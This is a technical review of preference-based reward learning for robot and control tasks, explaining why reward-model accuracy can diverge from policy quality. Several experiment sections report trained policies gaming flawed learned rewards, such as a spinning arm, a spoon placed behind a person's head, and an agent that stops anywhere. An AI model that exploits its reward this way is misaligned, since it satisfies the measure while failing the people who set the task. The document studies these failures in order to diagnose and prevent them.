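The error-free teacher is right by definition in a benchmark, because the ground-truth reward defines the task. Outside the benchmark, a hand-written reward is somebody's attempt to specify what people want. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues compared one such reward with a person's judgement. They trained a drone to fly powerloops (continuous vertical loops). The reward favours speed along a circle and penalises jerky commands and leaving the circle's plane.

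One person gave 1,000 labels comparing pairs of simulated flights, including 76 ties. On the other 924 pairs, the reward's ranking matched the person's 561 times, or 60.7%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If the pairs were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 points, so the reward reflects the person's taste, but only weakly.

An earlier version of the paper, *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences* (2025), reports this figure as "a human accuracy of 60.7%". The later version presents it as a failing of the reward. The figure fits either description. On each of the 363 pairs where the reward and the person disagree, one of them must be wrong by any given standard, so their error rates add up to at least 39.3%. The reward could be wrong on 39.3% of pairs and the person on none, the reverse, or anything in between.

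Merk and colleagues argue that the labels were good, and this is supported by the fact that a policy trained on them flew the loops in simulation and on a real 220-gram drone. However, one person's labels do not show how consistently that person, or people in general, would judge the same flights, and Merk and colleagues recommend using several annotators. They also note that the camera angle affects how good a manoeuvre looks, and that an observer cannot directly see thrust or rates of rotation. The reward's penalty for jerky commands concerns quantities of this kind.

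Measuring accuracy against this reward would be misleading. A reward model that predicted the person's every choice would score only 0.61, while one that copied the formula would score 1.0 despite disagreeing with the person on almost four pairs in ten. Hand-written rewards are still useful for testing whether a learning method can recover the reward behind a set of labels, as most controlled experiments do, but high accuracy in such a test doesn't mean that people would like the resulting behaviour. Hand-written rewards probably match people's preferences better for a task with a plain goal, such as opening a drawer, than for a stunt that people judge partly by its style.

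### Vision-language models as labellers

A vision-language model needs only a written description of the task, but its labels can be close to random. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) tested two small open models on simulated robot arms. Ovis2 (16 billion parameters) labelled images from four Meta-World tasks, and Qwen3-VL (8 billion) labelled images from three tasks in a cluttered kitchen.

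The test used 100 images from expert runs for each task and asked about every pair in both orders, including each image with itself, which made 10,000 questions per task. The correct answer was the image in which the object was closer to its goal or, if the object was in the same place in both, the image in which the gripper was closer to the object. Accuracy in the table excludes questions on which the model expressed no preference.

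| Task | Chose first image | Chose second image | No preference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 1,906 | 8,094 | 0 | 59.4% |
| Window open | 639 | 9,361 | 0 | 54.7% |
| Drawer open | 567 | 9,335 | 98 | 47.7% |
| Door open | 1,117 | 8,857 | 26 | 48.5% |
| Microwave | 5,436 | 3,951 | 613 | 75.3% |
| Top burner | 5,356 | 4,081 | 563 | 70.2% |
| Light switch | 3,703 | 5,590 | 707 | 60.4% |

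On the drawer and the door, Ovis2 did no better than always choosing the second image, which would score 49.5%. On all four of its tasks, at least 80% of the labels that expressed a preference favoured the second image. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a labeller that judged only the content would have chosen each position equally often.

The counts show how much information the biased labels still contain. Each position held the better image in 4,950 questions. On the window task, let f be the number of times Ovis2 chose the first image and was right. Apart from the few questions that compare an image with itself, its 5,470 correct answers consist of these f and the 4,950 questions in which the second image was better, minus those it got wrong by choosing the first:

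f + 4,950 − (639 − f) = 5,470.

This gives f = 580, so Ovis2 was right about 91% of the time when it chose the first image, but only 52% of the time when it chose the second. Asking about each pair in both orders and keeping only the pairs with the same winner both times would leave at most 639 of the 4,950 pairs, but about nine in ten of those labels would be right.

During training, showing pairs in random order limits the damage from a labeller's position bias, because the two orders of a pair tend to produce contradictory labels that cancel out. Müller and Kudenko also use the labels only for potential-based shaping, so errors slow the agent's learning but don't change which policy is best. In a test, a fixed order would be a serious flaw, because if the better clip always came second, a labeller could score 1.0 by always answering "second".

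The answers treated as correct in this study depend on a rule that Müller and Kudenko chose. They describe a pair of images: in the first, the arm has moved the object closer to the goal but lost its grip, and in the second, it has made less progress but holds the object firmly. Their rule ranks the first image higher, but a person might reasonably prefer the second. A single camera view may also hide the distances that determine the correct answer.

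### Training a model to compare whole videos

Liang and colleagues trained Robometer, a vision-language model, specifically to judge robots. Its training data contain over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. The preference labels rank a successful run above a failed one, a run of the requested task above a run of some other task, and a video played forwards above the same video with part of it rewound, so people did not have to compare trajectories. Leaving out the rewound videos hurt performance most, lowering Kendall's tau on new scenes from 0.64 to 0.48.

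Labels based on success and failure can be wrong too. In one of the source datasets, a vision-language model had judged whether each run succeeded. Liang and colleagues used another vision-language model to filter out mislabelled, impossible and irrelevant runs, which removed 45% of the dataset.

The test of Robometer used 500 pairs sampled from each of six datasets that the model had not seen. The comparison model was GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, which was given only the final frame of each video. On pairs of differing quality, Robometer ranked 82.5% correctly on average and GPT-5-mini 55.5%. On pairs showing different tasks, the figures were 97.6% and 65.1%.

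This comparison changes several things at once. Robometer had special training and saw eight frames of each video, while GPT-5-mini had neither advantage. GPT-5-mini's lowest score was 48.6%, but it could answer that there was no discernible difference, and Liang and colleagues do not state how they scored those answers. If such answers counted as errors, a model that often gave them could score below 50% even if most of its other answers were right.

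The smaller datasets also contain far fewer than 500 distinct pairs. One has 24 trajectories, with two failed, two suboptimal and two successful runs for each of four tasks. That gives 12 pairs of unequal quality per task, or 48 in total. Robometer's 75.0% on this dataset would correspond to 36 of the 48. Even if these pairs were independent, the margin of error would be about 12 points.

Robometer's 82.5% accuracy comes from a part of the model that compares two videos and predicts which is better. During training, an agent gets its reward from a different part, which scores one video at a time. The 82.5% therefore measures how accurately the model labels pairs, not how accurately its reward ranks them.

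Training a real robot arm to move a bowl from a dish rack to the table exposed errors in the reward itself. The older model, RoboReward, gave its top score to 45 failures and only 6 successes, often because the arm had moved the wrong object. Robometer identified 18 successes and labelled no failures as successes. The arm's success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward.

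### Questions without an answer

A labeller that is allowed to abstain can avoid guessing, but it then answers mainly the easy questions. In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this with five vision-language models. They took pairs of frames from demonstrations of Meta-World tasks and varied the time between the frames. A conservative prompt encouraged the models to abstain when the evidence was unclear.

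The first two columns of results are averages over the models and tasks that Wu and colleagues report. The last two are estimates, based on those averages, of what accuracy would be if each abstention counted as half a success or as an error.

| Frames apart | Abstained | Accuracy when answering | Abstention as half a success | Abstention as an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% | 53% | 15% |
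| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% | 60% | 25% |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% | 65% | 32% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% | 75% | 51% |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% | 86% | 71% |

For frames 11 to 20 steps apart, accuracy on the same answers can be 97%, 65% or 32%, depending on how abstentions are counted, so a study should report the abstention rate beside the accuracy. A test set made of the answered pairs will also be easy, since most of them have wide gaps.

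These labels look much better than those in Müller and Kudenko's study. The only task in both sets of results is opening a drawer, where Müller and Kudenko found 47.7% accuracy, while Wu and colleagues found 61% for the closest frames and over 99% for the most distant. However, the models, prompts and pairs all differed, and the conservative prompt led the model to abstain in many cases where it might have guessed. Wu and colleagues had also seen a bias towards the second clip with an earlier prompt, but largely removed it by having the model describe each clip separately before comparing them.

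Each question took about 30 seconds, so abstentions waste time. SPEAR trains a small network to predict whether the labeller will answer, and multiplies that probability by the label's expected information gain. Wu and colleagues counted the questions needed to reach a 30% success rate in opening a drawer. Random selection took 1,640 questions, of which 55.5% went unanswered, leaving 729 labels. SPEAR's selection took 960, of which 29.6% went unanswered, leaving 676. The number of labels was almost the same, so most of the reduction came from asking fewer questions that went unanswered. Total training time fell from 13.6 to 9.1 hours.

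Wu and colleagues then built a simulated teacher that abstains and errs at the rates they had measured. It abstains most often on close pairs and is also more likely to be wrong on the close pairs it does answer. B-Pref's skipping teacher instead discards pairs in which both clips are poor. With the new teacher, selecting pairs at random led to a final success rate of 14.0% in opening the drawer. Selecting by information gain alone raised this only slightly, to 21.0%. Selecting only by how likely the teacher was to answer raised it to 69.7%, and combining the two criteria raised it to 80.7%.

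The new teacher uses the difference in two clips' true returns as a proxy for how different they look, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge is a heuristic. The proxy can be inaccurate because, for example, a gripper that has just closed on a handle may look almost the same as one that has just missed it, although their returns soon differ widely.

### Correcting a score for label errors

Random label errors impose a ceiling on accuracy, and they also make models look more alike below that ceiling. Suppose a reward model orders a share a of the test pairs correctly and each label is right with probability q. If the two kinds of error are independent, the model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so

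measured accuracy = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q).

If each label is correct with probability q = 0.8, a model with a true accuracy of 0.9 has a measured accuracy of 0.74, and one with a true accuracy of 0.8 has a measured accuracy of 0.68. The difference shrinks from 10 points to 6. In general, label errors multiply the difference by 2q − 1. At q = 0.8, detecting it with the same confidence takes nearly three times as many pairs as with perfect labels.

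An agreement study can be used to estimate q. If two people label the same pairs independently and each is right with probability q, they agree on a share q² + (1 − q)² of them. Agreement of 68% implies q = 0.8, assuming people are right more often than not. A reward model's measured accuracy of 0.74 then corresponds to a true accuracy of 0.9. This correction is rough because people and reward models both make most of their errors on close pairs, so their errors are not independent.

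The calculation also fails if the labellers share a bias. Two people who watch from the same camera angle may miss the same fault and agree on the wrong answer. Such errors can raise the measured accuracy instead of lowering it. If a consistent bias makes 20% of the labels wrong in both the training and the test data, a reward model that learns the bias completely will have a measured accuracy of 1.0 but a true accuracy of 0.8. Collecting more labels from the same source would not reveal the problem, but relabelling part of the test set by other means could, for instance by showing a second camera angle or checking whether the drawer opened.

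## Experiments that train a policy on an accurate reward model

Tien and colleagues trained policies on reward models that had scored well on held-out pairs. They used several simulated tasks, with error-free labels and runs of a noisy expert. Many of the policies failed badly. Later experiments with other tasks and training methods had more mixed results.

### High accuracy and poor policies

Besides Reacher, Tien and colleagues used two tasks in which a robot arm helps a person. In Feeding, the arm has to bring a spoonful of food to the person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it has to scratch a spot on the person's arm. To make reward learning easy, they used their largest dataset, 52,326 pairs, and gave the reward model every quantity that the true reward depends on. Each policy trained for a million steps, and the results are averages over three seeds.

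| Task | Test accuracy | Success, policy from learned reward | Success, policy from true reward | Learned return of the former | Learned return of the latter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns help distinguish a wrong reward from a failed search for a good policy. If only the search had failed, the learned reward would still give a higher return to the good policy, which was trained on the true reward. In all three tasks, it gave a higher return to the bad policy. This shows only that the learned reward misorders these two policies, and a third policy might score even higher and also be good. But there is no reason to expect longer training on this learned reward to lead to the good policy.

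The test set contained no preference pairs like the one between the bad policy and the good one. Suppose ten runs of the bad Reacher policy were added to the 60 test trajectories, and the model ranked all ten above all 60 although they were truly worse. That would add 600 misordered pairs, plus 45 pairs among the ten runs, of which the model would order perhaps half correctly. Accuracy would fall from 0.966 to about 0.72.

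More data raised accuracy on all three tasks but did not reliably help the policies. It helped on Feeding, where increasing the number of pairs from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326 raised test accuracy from 0.891 to 0.960 to 0.976 and success from 5.7% to 43.7% to 60.3%. On Reacher, accuracy rose from 0.939 to 0.966 and success from 4% to 10%, but the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7, probably because the true reward penalizes torque and the last policy used a lot of it. Success on Itch Scratching never exceeded 1.3%. On Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, the most accurate model (0.943) produced a policy with a true return of −747, compared with 179 for a policy trained on the true reward.

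Tien and colleagues show that a reward model can order 97% of test pairs correctly and still be nearly useless for training. They selected their main tasks because those tasks exhibit this problem, so their results can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

### HalfCheetah, where the search failed

HalfCheetah is the exception among their tasks and shows why the check on learned returns matters. The policy trained on its true reward had a true return of 3,447.

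| Training pairs | Validation accuracy | True return of policy from learned reward | Its learned return | Learned return of the good policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 0.971 | 1,627 | 1,608 | 1,101 |
| 7,140 | 0.993 | 2,968 | 684 | 676 |
| 52,326 | 0.997 | 1,237 | 191 | 816 |

The learned returns suggest that the most accurate reward model was not the worst, though it might seem so from the accuracies and true returns alone. With 780 pairs, the model clearly favoured the worse policy, so the reward was at fault. With 7,140 pairs, it scored the two policies almost equally, and they were fairly close. With 52,326 pairs, it ranked them correctly, and the search was at fault.

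Tien and colleagues expect that more careful tuning and longer training on that last reward would have produced a good policy, but they did not test this. They think reward learning succeeded here because the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the model received directly as an input. It is less clear why policy training failed. The learned reward may have differed too little between behaviors near the starting policy, which would have slowed learning, or the three seeds may have been unlucky.

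### The spinning arm and the misplaced spoon

The true reward in Reacher penalises the squared torques and the distance between the fingertip and the target. It does not depend directly on the joints' speeds, but the reward model received them as inputs. To see what the model had learned, Tien and colleagues computed the gradient of its reward with respect to each input at every step, which measures how much the reward changes when that input changes slightly.

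In the training data, fast states had slightly higher true rewards than slow ones, and the model learned a small positive slope for speed. Such a slope has little effect on test accuracy. If it adds 0.1 to the reward per unit of speed, and speeds in the data differ by at most 2 units, it shifts a step's reward by at most 0.2. At a speed of 50 it adds 5, which can outweigh the rest of the reward. The trained arm folded up and spun. The model correctly ranked a folded, still arm below one that reached the target, but it ranked a folded, spinning arm above both.

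The spoon went behind the person's head because of a different error. The reward model used a relevant input, the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, but learned the wrong relationship between that input and the reward. The slope for this input should change sign when the spoon passes the mouth, but the learned slope stayed almost constant, as in the earlier example of the hand on a rail. The Itch Scratching model had the same error. It also rewarded movement in two of the arm's joints, so the policy turned the last section of the arm in circles near the itch.

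### What made the failures worse

Tien and colleagues then varied one factor at a time.

Removing the inputs that play no part in the true reward greatly improved the Reacher policy. Its performance fell almost linearly with the number of these distractors that remained. Test accuracy rose only slightly when they were removed, so it was a poor indicator of the large change in the policy. On Feeding, removing distractors did not help, because the misleading input was one that the true reward depends on.

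Policies improved steadily with network size only on Feeding with the largest dataset. On Reacher with the same amount of data, they improved at first but then became worse than with the smallest network. With few preference pairs, larger networks produced worse policies and also had lower validation accuracy.

Label errors could make policies much worse without lowering the reward model's accuracy. Tien and colleagues tested labels from four of *B-Pref*'s teachers: stochastic, myopic, skipping and mistaken. With the stochastic and skipping teachers, test accuracy was at least as high as with the error-free teacher, but the policies were far worse. Some models with a validation accuracy of 0.995 led to worse policies than models with 0.985 that had trained on less data. The stochastic teacher mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs, and adding more of its labels seemed to worsen the problem even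 though the share of errors stayed the same. In theory such noise can help, but only with far more data.

Hiding relevant information from the reward model was even more harmful. When the Feeding reward model could not observe the food, it rewarded bringing the spoon close to the mouth, and the robot spilled the food on the way. The robot succeeded in 4.0% of trials, compared with 97.3% when the reward model could observe everything. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0% of trials without observing the food, so only the reward model needed that information.

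The 97.3% is also far above the 60.3% in the main experiment, although both reward models had all the relevant inputs, so failure on Feeding was not inevitable. A larger network probably explains the difference, since Tien and colleagues report the same distribution shift for the better model as for a larger network.

In Itch Scratching, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, far enough from the last point of contact, without pressing too hard. The model received all the positions and forces needed to determine this, including those from the previous step. But more data, a larger network, fewer distractors and correct labels did not produce a policy that scratched. The only change that helped was adding an input indicating whether a scratch had just occurred, which raised performance drastically. Tien and colleagues suspect that the networks learn simple correlations that hold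 throughout a run instead of a rule that combines several inputs.

They also tried to keep the policy close to the training data. They trained a classifier to distinguish states and actions in the preference data from those the policy produced, and subtracted its estimate of the difference from the reward. None of the four penalty strengths helped, and performance got even worse. The classifier was fixed during policy training, so the agent could exploit its errors as well as the reward model's. This result does not contradict the guarantee for penalised training, which assumes that the size of the shift from the training data is known exactly.

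Adding labelled pairs from the policy's own behaviour, as described earlier, did not cure the problem either.

### Planted cues and stated reasons

Tien and colleagues found misleading inputs after the fact, but other researchers plant them deliberately so that they know in advance which cue is false. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) does this in six small grid tasks. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. In runs where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, still water predicts success, so a reward model may learn to reward still water. The agent can then get that reward by stopping anywhere.

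Across five seeds, the methods differed in how often the reward model learned the false goal. In a task with lava to avoid, standard learning from preference pairs gave an average return of 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8 because some seeds succeeded and others failed completely. A method that chose informative runs and sorted them into one complete ranking averaged 17.7, with a standard deviation of 2.0. Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence for this method's advantage as not particularly strong. On a task with doors, every method did poorly.

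A label that says only which run is better cannot separate two cues that always occur together. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, add a short reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, φ. A frozen language model turns the task description into a list θ and the reason into a list ψ, both of the same length as φ. The reward is the product φ·θ. The method splits φ into the part that points in the direction of the reason,

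φ_reason = ((φ·ψ) / (ψ·ψ)) ψ,

and the remainder, so each trajectory's reward also splits into two parts. Training makes the reason's part account for the preference. The strict version of the method also pushes the remainder's reward towards the same value for both trajectories, and a looser version only requires it to differ less than the reason's part does.

Suppose the winner gets 1.6 from the reason's part and 0.6 from the remainder, and the loser gets 0.8 and 1.8. The model then wrongly ranks the loser higher, 2.6 to 2.2, perhaps because the remainder contains colour. If training brought both remainders to 1.2, the winner would rank higher, 2.8 to 2.0. At test time the model uses the total, so no reason has to be supplied.

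Hwang and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm that had to pick up or place the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. One held-out test kept these colours, and the other swapped them. The table shows accuracy for models trained on both tasks, averaged over three seeds.

| Training method | Pick, same colours | Pick, swapped | Place, same colours | Place, swapped |
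|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, no reasons | 0.953 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.820 |
| Reasons as an extra training target | 0.940 | 0.620 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 0.993 | 0.820 | 1.000 | 0.940 |
| ReCouPLe, looser | 0.967 | 0.633 | 1.000 | 0.807 |

Scores with the original colours barely predict the differences that appear after the swap. The contrast is greater when the model sees camera images. On a pulling task, an ordinary model's accuracy was 1.000 with the original colours and 0.053 after the swap, so it had learned to rely almost entirely on colour rather than size. The strict version of ReCouPLe, trained on four tasks, still had an accuracy of 0.980 after the swap.

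With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, accuracy on the swapped Pick test was still 0.783. Replacing the one standard reason with 16 paraphrases raised accuracy from 0.820 to 0.867, and doubling the number of labels to 2,000 per task raised it to 0.913. Accuracy was lower on a new task, picking up and placing an object. After training on three other Meta-World tasks, the two versions of ReCouPLe ordered 66.3% and 62.7% of the new task's pairs correctly, compared with 54.7% without reasons.

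Hwang and colleagues then used the models to add rewards to stored runs of mixed quality, and trained policies on those runs. Policies trained with ReCouPLe's rewards succeeded more often than those trained with the other models' rewards. However, accuracy did not predict which tasks would gain the most. Pulling was one of the two tasks with a noticeable advantage, but with four training tasks and no camera images, both versions of ReCouPLe were less accurate on it after the swap (0.860 and 0.867) than the model without reasons (0.907).

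This test is less demanding than the one Tien and colleagues used, because training on stored runs usually keeps a policy close to behaviour in the data. A program also supplied all the reasons, and in the cube tasks they were always correct. People might give vague reasons, or reasons that do not match what they actually responded to.

### Rewards that cannot train a new policy

When researchers collect labels while the policy trains, they usually judge the reward model by that policy. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) show in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that this can hide a bad reward. After training the original policy, which they call the sampler, they froze the learned reward and used it to train a new policy, the relearner, from random weights.

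McKinney and colleagues trained reward models on HalfCheetah using a simulated teacher's comparisons of 2,000 pairs of 50-step segments, collected over 50 rounds. They kept the number of labels fixed and varied how long the sampler trained between rounds, up to a total of eight million steps. For each setting, they learned ten reward models and trained five relearners on each. Training the sampler for longer improved its performance but made the relearners worse. Judging the reward models by the sampler's performance, as is usual, would therefore have favored the ones that were worst for training a new policy.

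McKinney and colleagues looked at the pairs for an explanation. In a run with eight million steps, most of the segments had high true returns because the sampler had quickly become skilled. In a run with one million steps, the segments ranged from poor to good. They suggest that a reward model trained mostly on skilled behaviour gives poor guidance to a relearner, which starts out unskilled. They measured returns, not pairwise accuracy, but test pairs from the same source would also contain little unskilled behaviour. Tien and colleagues' data instead lacked the extreme behaviour of an optimised policy.

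A second experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The samplers rarely left that room, so the data barely constrained the reward outside it. With a single network as the reward model, some relearners did much better than their samplers, and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. A single network sometimes gave a very high reward to a cell that the data did not cover. Five networks seldom make the same error, so averaging reduces it. The samplers performed about the same with either reward model, so looking only at their results would have missed the difference.

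Longer sampler training may not always harm relearners. McKinney and colleagues found no such harm in a smaller grid, and HalfCheetah's true reward is unusually simple. The reward needs to pass the relearning test if a team wants to reuse it with a better learning algorithm or a different network, but a team that needs only one working policy can keep the sampler and discard the reward.

### When accuracy and policies improved together

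In most of the experiments so far, accuracy and performance diverged, but Kaufmann and colleagues provide evidence to the contrary. Their method, ResponseRank, uses information about how strong each preference is. In the control experiments, it took random groups of 16 labelled pairs, sorted each group by the true gap in return, and trained the reward model to predict larger gaps for pairs higher in the order. The comparison model was trained with plain Bradley-Terry, using only which item in each pair was preferred.

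The pairs came from agents at several stages of training. The reward models were trained on 4,000 pairs and validated on 1,000. Three tasks involved controlling MuJoCo robots, and the fourth, merge-v0, was a highway driving task with a few discrete actions. The table gives means over five runs, with standard deviations for the returns.

| Task | Accuracy, Bradley-Terry | Accuracy, ResponseRank | True return, Bradley-Terry | True return, ResponseRank |
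|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.995 | 0.998 | 5,084 ± 621 | 5,345 ± 312 |
| Swimmer | 0.948 | 0.979 | 21 ± 24 | 168 ± 145 |
| Walker2d | 0.996 | 1.000 | 2,532 ± 571 | 2,364 ± 1,183 |
| merge-v0 | 0.845 | 0.843 | 11.6 ± 0.3 | 12.1 ± 0.2 |

Swimmer had the largest gain in accuracy and by far the largest proportional gain in return, although its results varied greatly between runs. HalfCheetah improved a little on both measures. Walker2d had near-perfect accuracy but a slightly lower return. The policies for merge-v0 improved with no gain in accuracy.

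Kaufmann and colleagues repeated these experiments with three levels of noise in the rewards used to generate the labels, for a total of 16 comparisons. ResponseRank had higher accuracy in 15 and higher final return in 12. The more accurate model produced the better policy in 11. If accuracy had no bearing on the policies, a result at least this good would occur about one time in ten, and the comparisons are not fully independent because they share tasks. The trend is therefore positive but weak. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the experiments as small and many of the differences as within the margin of error.

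The better policies also can't be attributed to accuracy in this design, because ResponseRank changes the size of the predicted gaps as well as their order. Since the accuracies differed so little, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the policies improved because the rewards were better shaped, meaning they guided learning more effectively.

On HalfCheetah, the accuracy of the ResponseRank models fell from 0.998 without noise to 0.864 with the most noise, but the return fell only from 5,345 to 4,891. On merge-v0, accuracy fell from 0.843 to 0.714 and the return did not fall. This is probably partly because the noise also affected the validation labels, which lowered the highest accuracy the models could reach. If so, the reward models deteriorated less than their accuracy suggests.

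### One part that ranks and another that rewards

A network can have several output parts, called heads, that share most of their computation, and the head that ranks preference pairs accurately may not be the one that supplies the reward. Nie and colleagues tested such a case with Event2Reward, a model that uses visual observations of a robot arm to estimate the arm's progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent receives the task's own reward for success, plus potential-based shaping that uses the progress estimate as the potential.

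They started from one model, trained to predict what fraction of a successful run had passed, and continued its training in several ways. One version kept the time labels and added trajectory preferences, with a separate head that learned to pick the successful run from a pair. Another kept the time labels and added what they call progress relations. For example, if the arm drops a cup and picks it up again, progress must be lower after the drop than before the drop or after the recovery.

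On the four tasks used for policy training, the preference head ranked 98.3% of held-out pairs correctly. The table shows the policies' success rates, both averaged over all of training and at the end of training. Both rates are means over the four tasks and five seeds.

| Source of the shaping reward | Average during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| None, task reward only | 14.9% | 27.1% |
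| Time labels | 19.6% | 46.1% |
| Time labels and trajectory preferences | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| Progress relations alone | 8.3% | 17.9% |
| Time labels and progress relations | 36.7% | 74.7% |

Training the model to rank whole runs almost perfectly made no difference to the policies. The preference head compares two complete videos, while the agent's reward comes from the progress head, which scores single moments. Training the preference head changes the network that both heads share, but nothing forces the progress head's score to reflect a dropped cup. The 98.3% is therefore the accuracy of a different function from the one that trained the agent. An accuracy figure is evidence about the reward only if it is computed from the scores that the agent receives.

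Nie and colleagues also tested the progress head by measuring how often its estimate fell when the arm lost progress and never regained it. The estimate fell 41.6% of the time with time labels alone, 48.6% with added preferences and 54.5% with added relations. Preferences thus improved the progress estimates somewhat without improving the policies. Each figure comes from a single trained reward model, so another training run might have given a different order.

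The model trained on progress relations alone did best on this measure, at 58.9%, and produced the worst policies. Its estimates were close to zero and varied within a run by only 0.002 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.5 for the model that also had time labels. On one failed run it ordered 15 of 16 comparisons correctly with estimates between 0.0013 and 0.0036. Shaping rewards this small barely affect learning, so this is a robot-task example of a policy learning slowly from an accurate reward model. Nie and colleagues gave the shaping term the same weight for every model, so their experiment does not show how well these estimates would have worked after rescaling.

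## Tests of ranking metrics on reward functions of known quality

Researchers can test a ranking metric without training any policies if they write the reward functions themselves. They start from a task's true reward, make versions with progressively larger errors, and check whether the metric ranks them from least to most flawed.

Wang, Ou and colleagues built five reward functions for HalfCheetah in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*. The first is the true reward, which favours running forward and penalises excessive effort. The second adds potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The third and fourth add a small and a large bonus, respectively, for holding the body at a particular height, and the fifth is random. A good metric should score the true and shaped rewards equally, followed by the small-bonus, large-bonus and random rewards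 in descending order.

### A ranking score that allows for ties

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) of Muslimani and colleagues measures how well a reward function's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's. Its formula is Kendall's tau-b, a version of tau that corrects for ties:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties.

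The four trajectories in the first worked example have true returns of 10, 7, 4 and 1. A model that gives them returns of 8, 9, 3 and 3 orders four pairs correctly, reverses one and ties one, so its TAC is (4 − 1) / √(6 × 5) = 0.55. Its pairwise accuracy is 0.67 if the tie counts as an error and 0.75 if it counts as half a success. Without ties, TAC is ordinary Kendall's tau and contains the same information as accuracy.

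TAC can also include policies whose outcomes depend on chance, which can reveal errors that single trajectories do not. In the driving example, a reward function ranked all three trajectories correctly but put a policy that sometimes crashes above staying parked. If the person would rather stay parked, adding that policy as a fourth item puts one of the six pairs out of order, and TAC drops from 1 to 0.67.

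People can rank only a few behaviours, so Muslimani and colleagues tested how many are enough. They scored 54 reward functions in Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid game in which the agent has to keep itself fed but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Scores based on 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores based on 1,200, and the average rose to 0.93 with 25 trajectories. The trajectories came from agents of low, medium and high skill. Muslimani and colleagues recommend this variety because a ranking of similar behaviours may not reveal a reward function's errors on other kinds of behaviour.

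### Choosing and tuning rewards

Muslimani and colleagues then tested whether TAC helps people choose a reward function. Eleven people with experience of reinforcement learning saw two reward functions at a time and tried to pick the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. They picked the reward function that trained better policies 65% of the time without TAC and 93% of the time with it, and a plot of the two rankings raised this to 95%. Muslimani and colleagues report a relative improvement of 41%, which is about 28 percentage points in absolute terms. Participants also rated mental workload at 2.0 on a seven-point scale with TAC and 3.2 without it.

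Most of the choices were between a reward function that worked and one that failed. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse one avoided hunger for an average of fewer than two steps per episode, compared with 30 to 52 steps for the better one. The expert's ranking also came from the measure used to score the policies. The study is good evidence that TAC helps people avoid useless reward functions, but it provides little evidence about whether TAC helps them choose between two good ones.

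*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* also set a harder task, in which another 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a Lunar Lander reward function to match one expert's preferences on 15 pairs of trajectories. All 11 could see each trajectory's return under their current weights, and six of them also saw the TAC score. Policies trained on those six people's final reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for policies trained on the other five people's. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

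Even with TAC, participants changed the weights an average of 44 times. The follow-up therefore also trains reward models to maximise TAC automatically. TAC changes in jumps as pairs switch order, which gives gradient-based training no slope to follow, so the method replaces it with a smooth approximation called Soft-TAC:

Soft-TAC = average over pairs of tanh(α × (R(preferred) − R(other))).

R is the learned return, and a larger α makes the curve steeper and closer to TAC itself. Soft-TAC differs from cross-entropy mainly on pairs where the model strongly disagrees with the label. If the model gives the preferred trajectory a return 5 lower than the other's, the cross-entropy gradient is at 99% of its maximum, while the Soft-TAC gradient with α = 1 is at only 0.02% of its maximum. Such a small gradient helps only if the label, rather than the model, is wrong.

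In tests with human preferences, policies trained on Soft-TAC rewards did somewhat better than those trained on cross-entropy rewards, but the differences were not statistically significant. The Soft-TAC policies landed on the pad in 70% of Lunar Lander trials, and the cross-entropy policies in 50%. Their true returns were −23 and −31 respectively on Reacher, and 1,011 and 991 on Hopper. Both methods fell far short of training on the true reward, which gave 100% on Lunar Lander, −3 on Reacher and 2,540 on Hopper.

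Soft-TAC had a clear advantage over cross-entropy in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game, where the labels preferred faster laps. The only learned weight was on progress along the track. Training with Soft-TAC produced a weight of 7.0 and an average lap time of 271 seconds, compared with 0.5 and 278 seconds for cross-entropy. Under cross-entropy, a few misclassified pairs had enough influence in the opposite direction to stop the weight from growing.

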